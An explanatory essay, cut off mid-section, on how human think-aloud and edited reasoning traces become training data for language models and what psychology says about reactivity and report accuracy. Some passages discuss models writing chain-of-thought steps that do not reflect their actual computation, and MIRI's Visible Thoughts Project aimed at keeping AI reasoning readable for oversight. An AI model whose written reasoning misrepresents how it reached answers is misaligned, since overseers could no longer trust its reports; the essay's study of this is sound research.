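# Does Recording Human Reasoning Step by Step Change What AI Models Learn From It?

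## How does a person's reasoning become training data?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it by adjusting it until it predicts a large body of example text well. Some of that text records reasoning, such as worked solutions, proofs, and transcripts of people talking through a problem. A record of the steps that lead up to a person's or a model's answer is called a reasoning trace. Current models also write their own steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question.

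Psychologists collected reasoning traces from people for decades before anyone trained a language model on them. They worried that having to report a thought may change it and that the report may be untrue. Both problems remain when developers train models on traces, and the steps that a trained model writes may also not describe what the model computed.

A small puzzle, the Game of 24, is enough to illustrate the whole process. A player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them, using each number once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Dividing 8 by 8 gives 1, subtracting that from 7 gives 6, and multiplying by 4 gives 24.

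### From the thought to the training text

Suppose a solver first notices that 8 × 4 − 8 makes 24, but this leaves the 7 unused. She drops it, sees that the two eights cancel to 1, and has the answer a moment later. Some of this happens in words, some as a vague sense that the eights "go away", and some too fast for her to notice.

A researcher can record a person's reasoning on an arithmetic puzzle by asking her to think aloud, which means saying her thoughts during the task without explaining them. The result is a concurrent report, which might read: "Eight fours, thirty-two, take off eight, no, the seven. Eight over eight. One. Six. Six fours." This report omits the subtraction 7 − 1 and whatever made her notice the eights. If the researcher waits until she has finished, she gives a retrospective report instead. She may write that she looked for a way to make 6 because 6 × 4 is 24, which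 is a sensible plan but one she may never have had.

How much a record adds depends partly on what the recorder asked for. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training on chains of thought, distinguishes reasoning that annotators have to put into words from traces they leave as a by-product of answering. Her crossed-out "32 − 8" would be a by-product, but she wrote the paragraph about looking for a 6 because she was asked to.

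Speech then has to be turned into usable text, which can take several steps. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud while playing the Game of 24, for psychology research rather than to train a model. Every 20 seconds, software checked for speech and prompted quiet participants to say more. The transcription software turned silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you", which the researchers had to filter out. They dropped 1,240 of 6,400 trials, nearly a fifth, because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. A language model then converted each remaining transcript into a graph of moves from one set of available numbers to the next. The graph leaves out remarks that aren't moves, such as "There has to be some multiplication here". Automatic checks also sent graphs with faulty arithmetic back for correction,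 which catches the language model's mistakes but could presumably also remove mistakes the solver really made.

A trace meant for training often gets heavier editing. An editor might turn the solver's mumbling into this: "Since 24 = 6 × 4, we need to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8. 8/8 = 1, and 7 − 1 = 6. So (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24." The edited version removes the dead end, restores the missing subtraction, and opens with a reason that the editor supplied. It also hides the fact that making 6 was a choice, since 24 is also 3 × 8 and (4 + 7 − 8) × 8 solves the puzzle too. The editor could write "we need to make 6" only because they already knew the solution.

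Software now does much of this editing. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey methods in which a model rewrites traces in its own manner with the reference answer to guide it, and others in which a stronger model corrects individual steps. (In factored cognition the division into steps comes before any thinking: people split a hard question into small parts that can each be answered with little context.)

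Filtering changes a collection of traces even when it leaves each trace unedited. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes training a model to reason in Turkish, reports that of 12,368 generated mathematics solutions, 10,876 were reasoned in Turkish, 9,574 of those were also correct, and 9,566 remained after duplicates were removed. A correctness filter applied to human solutions would remove every failed attempt, including the instructive ones. Developers also typically cut off long traces after 16,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

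The traces in both of those works came from other models. This is now common practice, and it makes the human contribution less direct, because people wrote much of the text that the "teacher" model learned from, but the teacher writes the traces. Sometimes the teacher's actual chain of thought is unavailable too. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) used examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose chain of thought the researchers could not access, so they prompted it to write a simulated thinking trace before each response. Their student model learned the format of thinking from these simulated traces.

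Given a new puzzle, such as 5, 6, 9, 9, the trained model writes, "Since 24 = 4 × 6, we need to make 4 from 5, 9 and 9." The phrasing comes from the editor, so it doesn't show whether the model arrived at the 4 in anything like the way the sentence suggests.

### What the training measures

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict example texts word by word, and so to imitate them. Let x be the puzzle and let y₁, y₂, … be the tokens of the trace followed by the answer. The quantity that training tries to make small, called the loss, is

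L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to the token that actually comes next, given all the text so far. Suppose the trace has reached "7 − 1 =" and the next token is "6". If the model gave "6" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If it gave 0.1, the token adds about 2.30. Training shifts the parameters so that the total falls. Developers also decide which tokens count. In *TUDUM* the words of the prompt do not, and scoring begins at the marker that opens the model's thinking, so the whole trace is a target for imitation. Yu and colleagues describe one method that does the reverse and scores only the final answer.

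The solver's thinking appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose two people hand in the same edited trace, but one found the answer by cancelling the eights and the other copied it from a friend and made up a derivation. Every term in the sum is the same for both, so the model changes in the same way. Thinking can affect the model only by affecting the words in the trace. It often does so through false starts, typical errors and the order in which people try things. Over thousands of traces, these could teach a model a good deal about how people search, but they are also the first things an editor removes when tidying a trace.

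Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that training on long reasoning "compels" a model to capture "genuine problem-solving mechanics". The formula does not support "compels". Any two internal mechanisms that assign the same probabilities to the recorded tokens have the same loss, even if one does the arithmetic and the other has memorised the puzzle. With enough varied puzzles, memorising becomes difficult, and doing the arithmetic is then a good way to predict the text. But training favours whatever predicts the text, and an editor who already knew the solution may have written that text. To predict the "6" in "we need to make 6", the model has only the four numbers, so it must guess or do some of the search before writing any of it down. Hindsight in the traces may therefore push part of the reasoning out of the written steps, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental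 result.

Reinforcement learning on final answers, a form of outcome supervision, needs no record of human reasoning. The model writes its own steps and an expression, a checker tests whether the expression uses each number once and equals 24, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Both solutions to 4, 7, 8, 8 earn the same reward, and so would a nonsensical derivation that ended in one of them. Process supervision instead gives feedback on each step. A rater, or a model in the rater's place, marks "8/8 = 1" as good and "7 − 1 = 5" as bad. Here people contribute by judging steps, and a judge may end up rewarding legibility, meaning how easily a person can read and follow the steps, whether or not they reflect what the model did. Developers also combine methods. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compares reinforcement learning after a "warm start" of fine-tuning on traces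 with a "Zero" approach that skips the fine-tuning, so only the warm-started model begins reinforcement learning with reasoning habits imitated from those traces.

### Three questions that come apart

Recording a person's thinking may change it, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Report accuracy is how well the person's account matches the process that produced their answer. Machine-learning researchers use faithfulness to mean how well a trained model's written steps reflect the computation that produced its answer. People often treat these as one question, whether written reasoning can be "trusted", but the puzzle shows why they should be kept separate.

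A solver who would normally stare at the numbers until something struck her might, with a microphone on, go through the factor pairs of 24 aloud, one at a time. Recording has changed her thinking, but the transcript is still accurate because she did what it describes. It wouldn't show a psychologist how people solve the puzzle in silence, but it may be very useful to a developer looking for good steps for a model to imitate.

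Another solver finds the answer silently, not knowing that anyone will ask about it. When questioned afterwards, she says she was looking for a 6, but this is false, because the two eights caught her eye. There is no reactivity, since her report came too late to change how she solved the problem. If she believes her report, this is confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not cause the choice.

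A model trained on perfectly accurate records can still write unfaithful steps. It may have seen 4, 7, 8, 8 so often that its answer is settled before the first step, and it writes a derivation only because answers usually come with one. Conversely, a model that learned from the false story about looking for a 6 might write faithful steps. Given 5, 6, 9, 9, it might write that it needs a 4, work out 9/9 = 1 and 5 − 1 = 4, and use each written result to get the next. If someone altered a written number and the final answer changed to match, that would be evidence that the model was using the steps. They would be faithful to the model's computation even though the person behind the training text never thought that way. Reactivity is also loosely tied to faithfulness, because the same words train the model in the same way whether or not the microphone disturbed the solver.

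### The Visible Thoughts Project

Few people have set out to collect human thoughts and train a language model on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced such an attempt in November 2021. It hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand and perhaps more capable, though capability was not the aim. Many proposals for keeping AI under control assume that people will be able to read an AI's reasoning. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for those proposals but wanted evidence on how much of their work the systems of the time could do through readable steps.

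The material was interactive fiction, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" invents the world and narrates the result. MIRI chose this partly because models already wrote decent English paragraphs, and partly because an unusually introspective author could plausibly write down how and why they came up with the next passage.

MIRI's guide for authors divided the story into steps. Each step began with the dungeon master's thoughts, which made up most of the text, followed by the passage shown to the player, the player's action, and a restatement of that action as part of the story. Authors could also add short thoughts after the passage or the action, to note a new fact or work out what the player meant. They had to distinguish thoughts about the fictional world (a character recognises the shout) from thoughts about the story as a story (the shout is there to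 introduce the plot). MIRI expected around 250 words of thoughts per step and 1,000 steps per story, or "run". It estimated that a run would total about 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. A hundred runs would total 30 million words.

MIRI's announcement said that visible thoughts should play an active part in constructing the output, rather than explain what has happened. Putting the thoughts first helps the model use them this way, because it produces the passage with the thoughts already in front of it. The format does much less to ensure that the thoughts accurately report how the author wrote the passage. Someone could think of a centaur, write the scene, and then fill in a page of planning above it, and the file would look just like one where the planning came first. The guide also asked for the thoughts of a "simulated" dungeon master, in a set notation, and reviewers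 told applicants what to change before offering them a contract. MIRI was therefore buying something closer to skilled writing about how a storyteller might think than to a think-aloud transcript.

The training plan used the same kind of loss as ordinary fine-tuning. One mode of the model would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and a second would learn to predict the next passage from the story plus that thought. A model could do well at both and still have thoughts that explained little about its storytelling, and MIRI acknowledged that the method didn't constrain the model's internal workings. But MIRI had two sensible tests of faithfulness in mind. An untrained observer should be able to predict from the thoughts where the story was going, and editing the thoughts should change the story correspondingly.

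MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million for a batch of a hundred. By March 2023 it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes for new runs and was paying $10 a step, and in October 2023 it stopped recruiting writers. MIRI's *May 2024 newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for someone able to build an organisation around producing it, and "neither hope played out". Machine learning had also changed, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. The newsletter reports no trained model and no result on the hypothesis. It describes a failure to produce the data, which is little evidence about whether training on recorded human thoughts would have worked.

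For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues collected 10,556 notes from 1,058 users of AI chatbots on why they sent a message or how they reacted to the reply. Three leading models predicted users' next messages better when they could read these notes. The average similarity between the predicted and real messages rose from 21.6 to 30.6 on the paper's scale. This shows that the notes are useful, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate, because a reason someone made up on the spot can still predict the next message well if the person then acts consistently with it.

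## Does thinking aloud change how people solve problems?

Jin and colleagues asked people why they sent a message, which required them to come up with a reason. Thinking aloud requires less, because solvers only have to say what is already on their minds. Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether even this changes how people think. Much of the argument concerns a theory that K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed at Carnegie Mellon University.

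### What a person is able to report

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) starts from a standard model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four. Long-term memory holds far more, but they have to bring an item into short-term memory before they can talk about it. A concurrent report can therefore contain only what the person was attending to. A retrospective report draws on whatever is still in short-term memory plus whatever the person can retrieve, so it tends to get worse as time passes. Ericsson and Simon expanded the theory into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, in 1984 and revised it in 1993.

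Mental multiplication shows what a think-aloud transcript includes and what it leaves out. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, suggest 24 × 36 as a warm-up exercise and give some typical fragments: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "seven twenty". The speaker first works out 4 × 36. Four sixes are 24, so she carries the 2, and four threes are 12, plus 2 makes 14, which gives 144. She then adds 20 × 36, which is 720, to get 864. She says the carried digit and the partial products because she has to remember them while she does the next step. She doesn't say how she knows that four sixes are 24, because she retrieves that from long-term memory in a single step and has no intermediate steps to report.

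Whether talking disturbs thinking should then depend on how much extra work it takes to turn a thought into speech. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the speaker has to do | Predicted speed | Predicted course of thinking and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say thoughts that are already in words | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | Put images or other wordless thoughts into words, adding nothing | Somewhat slower | Largely unchanged, though the report may have gaps |
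| 3 | Explain, give reasons, or pick out only certain kinds of thought | No firm prediction, often slower in practice | May change, because the speaker attends to things she would otherwise have ignored |

Ordinary think-aloud instructions aim for Levels 1 and 2, but it is easy to slip into Level 3 without noticing. For example, a driver who has to call out every hazard isn't explaining anything, but she has the extra work of checking whether what she sees counts as a hazard. Ericsson and Simon therefore advise researchers to tell people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them to anyone. They recommend warm-up exercises because people, especially students, have a strong habit of explaining themselves.

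People who think aloud as intended speak in fragments and rarely correct themselves. People who explain their thinking check that a listener could follow, and Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes them towards more orderly strategies that are easier to communicate. The worked solutions developers like to train on look much more like explanations than like thinking aloud. So even if the theory is right that thinking aloud doesn't change how people think, it predicts that their thinking may change when they write out a tidy solution for a model to imitate, or when MIRI's authors compose a dungeon master's thoughts.

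### What happens to accuracy and speed

The early evidence mostly agreed with the theory. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Karpf in which 40 people thought aloud and 20 stayed silent while working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, marked the right choice. The groups did not differ reliably in how many problems they solved, but the talkers took about 50% longer. The theory predicts this for shapes and colours, which people can see without naming and can name without much trouble.

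Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later pooled the results of 94 studies in a meta-analysis. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, report its finding that asking people only to voice their current thoughts did not affect their performance, while asking for more, such as explanations, improved it. This is good evidence that plain thinking aloud has little effect on average accuracy, and that the theory's distinction between reporting thoughts and explaining them is about right.

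The studies behind the average varied in quality, though. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, quote the meta-analysts' remark that flawed comparisons are common because few researchers who had both a talking and a silent group set out to test for reactivity. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had earlier worried that researchers who find an effect may drop the study instead of publishing it, which would make thinking aloud appear to change problem solving less than it does.

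An average effect near zero can also result from opposite effects that cancel out. Russo and colleagues had 24 students do four tasks, with 45 scored problems in each. Each student did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a retrospective report after every problem. The tasks were adding three three-digit numbers mentally, solving five-letter anagrams, choosing between two gambles, and Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing figure in a three-by-three pattern. By Ericsson and Simon's criteria, thinking aloud should not have changed how people did two of these tasks.

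| Task | What the theory suggested | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Typical time on solved problems, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental addition | Some risk, because of the heavy memory load | 14 points lower | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | Safe, apart from possible slowing | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | Safe, apart from possible slowing | 20 points higher | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
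| Raven's matrices | Some risk, because pictures need translating into words | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

Thinking aloud made people less accurate at one task and more accurate at another, but it made no significant difference to accuracy over the four tasks together. It slowed people by a statistically reliable amount only on anagrams and gambles.

The gambles result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. In a typical problem, students had to decide whether a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30 was worth more on average. That takes two tedious multiplications (giving $2.21 and $2.32), and people like to take shortcuts. Russo and colleagues suggest, though they call it speculation, that students were more willing to do the multiplications when they knew someone would hear their mistakes. If they are right, the transcripts contain more careful reasoning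 than people normally use.

Each combination of task and reporting method had only six students, so a 20-point swing deserves some caution, and Russo and colleagues asked for a replication. A defender of the theory could also say that the gambles task must have involved Level 3 after all. Ericsson and Simon say that researchers can use the effect of talking as a clue to how people were doing a task, which is reasonable, but anyone who reclassifies a task because talking changed it can't then count the same result as support for the theory. Russo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the theory's own criteria to sort the tasks into safe and risky. They concluded that the only real assurance that talking has no effect comes from running a silent group for comparison.

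The effect of thinking aloud depends on the person as well as the task. The students' scores on Raven's matrices hardly changed, but Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found a large effect in older people. Their initial study had 30 younger and 31 older adults. According to Double and Birney, thinking aloud raised the older group's performance by an average of 11 IQ points and did not help the younger group. It made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness tested whether talking helps older people ignore irrelevant information and found no evidence that it does, so the cause remains unknown.

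Ali and Peebles found that thinking aloud made people worse at interpreting line graphs. They had some reason to expect no harm, because a graph stays in view, which puts little strain on memory, and people can describe it in ordinary words. They gave 60 psychology students at the University of Huddersfield six graphs to interpret, each relating three variables such as maize yield, plant density and nitrogen level. One group of 15 thought aloud while working out each graph. Another group studied each graph silently for as long as they liked and then told the experimenter what it showed. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if talking made no difference).

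Ali and Peebles used two more groups to test other explanations for the silent readers' better scores. A third group thought aloud and then gave a summary, in case the silent readers did better only because they gave a considered summary at the end. A fourth group thought aloud alone, in case the experimenter's presence had put the talkers off. When all 60 students were ranked by score, with higher ranks being better, the silent readers had an average rank of 40.8, compared with 24.6 for the ordinary talkers, 29.6 for those who added a summary and 27.0 for those left alone.

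Talking itself seems to have hurt performance, and Ali and Peebles say their results "definitively demonstrate" reactivity. That is too strong for groups of 15. Their wording also leaves it unclear whether the follow-up tests compared the two extra groups with the silent readers or with the ordinary talkers, and only a comparison with the silent readers would show that the extra groups did worse. But there was no time limit, so slowness can't easily explain the gap, and the theory allows talking to have few other effects in a task like this.

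Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, found no such harm on the verbal Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of ten trick questions. One asks what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place. The tempting answer is "first", but the correct answer is "second". In their first study, 47 people thought aloud and 52 did not, and they detected no effect on the number of correct answers or tempting wrong ones. With groups of this size, they could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. After each answer, everyone also had to say whether the tempting response had occurred to them. This may have made the silent group more reflective too, masking any effect of talking, though nobody has tested that.

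### Can the score stay the same while the reasoning changes?

Most of these studies compare how many answers people get right. That is a blunt way to find out whether their reasoning changed. Suppose people can approach a problem by several methods. Let qₘ be the share of attempts that use method m, and aₘ the chance that the method succeeds. Overall accuracy is then

A = Σₘ qₘ aₘ

If thinking aloud moves people from one method to another that works equally well, every q in the sum may change while A stays the same. In the Game of 24, some players try combinations of the four numbers, while others start from 24 and ask which pairs of numbers would produce it. If each method worked half the time, thinking aloud could switch every player from one to the other without changing the score. A psychologist who looked only at accuracy would find no reactivity, even though the transcripts would show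 a method that people don't use in silence.

Russo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that nobody has a perfect independent record of thinking to compare against. A shift in methods also matters for training, because it changes the steps a model imitates even if the human success rate stays the same.

Some tasks produce a written record even when people work silently, which allows a better test. Ericsson and Simon report that Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic with 64 who had worked silently on the same two problems at Yale. Because people write down each step of a proof, the researchers could compare whole searches, including dead ends. Both groups explored essentially the same possibilities about equally often. The comparison is weak because only seven people thought aloud and they came from a different laboratory,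 but it does address whether thinking aloud changes how people search for a solution.

Ericsson ran a similar comparison with a sliding-tile puzzle, but the result was less clear. People who thought aloud reached the same subgoals as silent solvers, and their searches had a similar structure, but they made more moves on the first several puzzles, possibly because the silent group planned further ahead. The talkers also had to tell an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group sat alone and typed, so thinking aloud may not have caused the difference.

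Wurgaft and colleagues ran the largest test of this question, comparing 640 people who thought aloud while playing the Game of 24 with 60 who were not asked to. The silent players solved 53% of their trials, and the talkers solved 49% on the same problems. If talking had no effect, a gap at least this big would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.067), so the result neither establishes a small harm nor rules one out. The difference in speed was clearer, with talkers averaging 125.1 seconds and silent players 117.7 (p = 0.008). Because every trial ended after three minutes, being slower could by itself have led talkers to solve slightly fewer problems, even if they searched for solutions in the same way.

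Only about 96 of the 640 people who thought aloud were assigned the same problems as the 60 who worked silently. The researchers divided the problems into 20 sets and assigned 32 people to think aloud on each, but they gave the silent group only three of those sets.

Wurgaft and colleagues then asked whether the same problems were hard for talkers and silent players. If talking changed how people reason, it should presumably make some problems harder and others easier, as it did for the tasks in Russo and colleagues' experiment. To measure how closely two groups agree when both are doing the same thing, Wurgaft's team split the talkers at random into two groups, whose success rates across problems had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation between talkers and silent players was 0.79, which was not significantly different (p = 0.74). Average times had a higher correlation between the conditions,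 0.95.

This rules out a large change in which problems people find hard. It is weaker evidence about methods, because some problems are hard with any method. Talkers solved 20% of the problems that require division and 59% of the others. A player who tries numbers at random and one who works back from 24 will both struggle if neither thinks of dividing. A few obstacles like that could keep the correlation high even if talking changed a good deal else. Wurgaft and colleagues built search graphs for the talkers, but the silent players left no transcripts, so they could not make the direct comparison that Newell and Simon made with written proofs.

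The talkers in the final data were also a selected group. Besides dropping the 1,240 trials that lacked relevant speech, the researchers removed all remaining trials from anyone who had lost at least half. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people and excluded 99 participants entirely. In addition to the automatic reminders, the researchers had asked people after each trial to rate how much they had been saying aloud, and told them to say more if they gave a rating of 3 or lower out of 5. A dataset of transcripts can't show whether the people who stayed quiet anyway reason like the ones who talk, and a model trained on it would learn only from people who find it natural to talk while they calculate.

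### What goes unsaid

A person may think exactly as she would have in silence and still leave much of her thinking out of the transcript. Ericsson and Simon give three reasons. Some steps, such as recognising a face or retrieving a familiar fact, never reach short-term memory. Others are there only briefly, and she moves on before saying them. If she reports her thinking afterwards, she may also have forgotten things she could have said at the time.

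For about 20% of correct answers in Byrd and colleagues' recordings, the speaker neither reconsidered a first response nor voiced any reason for an answer. A typical transcript of this kind contains only the word "2nd". The speaker may have seen the answer at once, met the question before (as about 27% of those who thought aloud said of at least one item), or thought about it without saying so. The raters who judged whether a speaker had voiced a reason agreed only moderately, so it is also uncertain which transcripts contain reasoning.

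The same doubt affects what Wurgaft and colleagues conclude about the Game of 24. They report that 47% of people who failed a problem that needed division never tried dividing, but the transcripts show only that these people never mentioned it. Only 9% of trials contained a spoken subgoal, such as "Can I make 12?", and 58% of participants never voiced one. By contrast, the edited solution to 4, 7, 8, 8 opened with "we need to make 6". People may seldom work backwards from 24, or they may often do it without saying so. Ericsson and Simon cite an old observation by the psychologist Karl Duncker that people tend not to voice a thought that leads them straight to the right action, which suggests that some subgoals went unspoken.

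As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so a novice may be able to report steps that an expert cannot. But in their later article, Ericsson and Simon say that experts who think aloud still voice planning, evaluation and reasoning. A chess master may compare two moves at length and be unable to say why those two occurred to her and thirty others didn't. A model trained on her transcript would get plenty of examples of comparing moves, but it would have to learn from the positions alone which moves to consider.

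Gaps are also more likely when the problem is hardest. Ericsson and Simon note that people tend to say less, or stop talking, under a heavy mental load. According to Russo and colleagues, the solver can either take some effort away from the problem to keep talking, which may change her thinking, or keep all of it on the problem and leave a gap in the record. Prompting her to speak encourages the first, so they advise researchers to train people beforehand and keep prompts to a minimum, even if the reports are less complete. Someone collecting training data may well prefer more prompting, since a transcript with a gap at the difficult step is of limited use to a model.

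Asking people about their reasoning afterwards is unlikely to fill the gaps, because they report less than they do while thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues had students report immediately after each problem, with either just their answer or the original problem in front of them. On Raven's matrices, people who saw only their answer made 4.6 statements on average, against 17.7 for people thinking aloud. On mental addition the drop was smaller, from 10.1 to 7.6, but the steps people forgot were mostly early ones. The number of low-level inferences fell by 82% and the number of final ones by 30%.

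When people could see the original addition problem again, their retrospective reports became longer than the reports people gave while adding (13.3 statements against 10.1). Russo and colleagues suspect fabrication. Anyone who can see the numbers can redo the sum and report those steps as memories, and might do so sincerely. But the researchers inferred this from counts of statements and had no independent record of what anyone had thought, so some of the extra steps may be real ones that people thinking aloud didn't mention. Reporting afterward also affected the thinking itself. The students knew they would have to give a report, and their accuracy shifted largely in the same direction as it did with thinking aloud.

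These findings concern speech, but people who produce reasoning for language models usually type it. Ericsson and Simon mention a study of creative thinking by Silveira in which people gave fewer or different ideas in writing than aloud, and evaluated and censored their ideas as they wrote. In an earlier experiment by Ali and Peebles, students who wrote down their interpretations of graphs were more accurate and more detailed than students who spoke them, though the researchers couldn't tell whether writing had helped or talking had hurt. The finding that plain thinking aloud doesn't change average accuracy is therefore weak evidence about people who type their reasoning, since they have time to reread it and can delete the part where they went wrong.

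## When does putting thoughts into words make people do worse?

Ericsson and Simon argue that thinking aloud shouldn't make a chess master play worse, even if she can't say why two moves occurred to her, because she only voices what is already on her mind. Other psychologists suspect that putting thoughts into words can make people do worse when a task depends on something they can't easily describe. Faces are the classic example, because people can recognise a face they have seen once and still describe it badly. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported that writing a description of a face made people worse at recognising it. They called this verbal overshadowing, and psychologists now use the term whenever people do worse on a memory, perception or insight task while or after putting their thoughts into words.

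### Describing a bank robber

In the 1990 experiments, people watched a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task, such as listing US states and their capitals. Later, everyone tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs, with the option of saying he was not there. In the best-known version, the people who had described him picked him out 25 percentage points less often than those who had not.

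The groups were small, and later studies tended to find a weaker effect. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and line-up and a plan worked out with Schooler. The description took five minutes, and the comparison group listed countries and capitals. By mistake, the plan put a 20-minute crossword after the description, whereas the best-known original experiment put it between the video and the description. When one laboratory noticed, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the intended order.

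| Order of events | Change in correct identifications after describing (95% interval) | Result in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, line-up | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) | −22 points, with a 10-minute gap |
| Video, crossword, description, line-up | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) | −25 points |

All 22 laboratories found that describing the robber just before the line-up made people worse at identifying him, which is unusually solid evidence for an effect in psychology. Describing him straight after the video did so little harm that no single laboratory could have distinguished it from zero, and the effect became visible only when Alogna's team pooled the results.

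It isn't clear why the timing matters so much, because changing the order changed both the delay before the description and the delay between the description and the line-up. In the harmful order, people described a face they had last seen 20 minutes earlier, then went straight to the line-up. Perhaps people describe a fading memory badly and the bad description interferes with recognising the face, or perhaps describing puts them in an unhelpful frame of mind that wears off if they do a crossword before the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that the difference matters to the police, since witnesses often give a description some time after a crime but seldom just before a line-up.

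Someone who thinks aloud also goes straight from words to the task, as in the order that made people do worse. But writing about a face for five minutes, with instructions to cover every feature, is very different from muttering "carry the 2" while doing arithmetic. Ericsson and Simon could accept the result and still maintain that plain thinking aloud is harmless.

### Getting stuck, then seeing it

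In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) tested the idea on problem solving. They used insight problems, which most people can solve but tend to get stuck on until the answer comes suddenly. In one, people have to explain how a dealer knows that a bronze coin marked "544 B.C." is a fake. The answer is that nobody making coins at the time could have known to count back from Christ. In another, people see ten coins arranged in a triangle and have to turn it upside down by moving only three.

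In the first two experiments, students had six minutes to work on each problem and stopped for 90 seconds after two minutes. During the break, some wrote a retrospective report of everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the problem, and others did a crossword. The students who wrote reports solved 35.6% of the problems, and those who did the crossword solved 45.8%.

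A break might have helped the crossword group by letting them forget a bad approach, so the second experiment added students who worked without a break. These students solved 51.2% of the problems, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for those who wrote reports. Since the break didn't help the crossword group, writing reports seems to have made the other group do worse.

Part of the gap appeared before the students wrote anything. In the first experiment, those who would write reports were already 6 points behind at the break, and the final gap was 10 points. In the second, they were about 4 points behind at the break. The early difference was too small to be reliable by itself, but the students knew they would have to report, and Schooler and colleagues suggest that they had begun silently putting their thinking into words. Russo and colleagues had seen accuracy shift in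 the same way when people expected to report afterwards. On one problem, a few students wrote the correct answer in their reports without recognising it.

The other two experiments tested thinking aloud. Students said whatever crossed their minds while they worked, with a reminder after 15 seconds of silence. They tackled three insight problems and three logic puzzles, which were similarly difficult but could be solved step by step. In the third experiment, talking made students worse at the insight problems and had almost no effect on the logic puzzles. The fourth found the same pattern among students who worked under the same instructions. The gap between those who talked and those who didn't was 35 points on the insight problems and less than 2 points on the logic puzzles.

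If talking simply used up attention or made students nervous, it should have hurt them on the logic puzzles too. Schooler and colleagues also considered whether students were too embarrassed to abandon an approach they had just announced, so they gave the other students in the fourth experiment a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should try another. Among the students who got the hint, those who talked still did 22 points worse on the insight problems.

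But the talkers who got the hint also did 29 points worse on the logic puzzles. Schooler and colleagues had raised this possibility beforehand but had not firmly predicted it. They suggest that the hint led students to search their memories for a trick, and that talking disrupts this kind of search. Even if they are right, the harm among these students was not limited to insight problems.

Even when people solve an insight problem aloud, the transcript may leave out the thinking that led to the solution. Schooler and colleagues cite a 1937 study by Durkin, who noticed that people thinking aloud usually went quiet for a moment just before the solution came to them.

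### Why later experiments disagree

Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg suspected that the 1993 result came from the way the students had learned to think aloud. Their training was brief, and the only practice problem was a logic puzzle, which may have encouraged them to explain themselves or to treat the insight problems as logic puzzles too. Fleck and Weisberg gave people more training and tested them on the candle problem, where the task is to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. *Verbalization and problem solving* (Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, 2010) reports that the 34 people who thought aloud did no worse than the 18 who worked silently.

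Fleck and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, found no harm from thinking aloud on three more insight problems, including the triangle of coins. They had 45 students think aloud and 22 work in silence. With a silent group that small, they could easily have missed a 15-point drop in performance, but a 35-point drop on each of the three problems would have been hard to miss.

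Gilhooly and colleagues noticed that at least two of the three insight problems in the 1993 think-aloud experiments involved picturing objects in space, while the logic puzzles were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore have hurt performance because students had to translate pictures into words, whether or not the problem needed insight. To separate the effects of insight and spatial thinking, they gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of verbal insight, spatial insight, verbal step-by-step and spatial step-by-step. Half the students thought aloud, after practising on both insight and ordinary problems.

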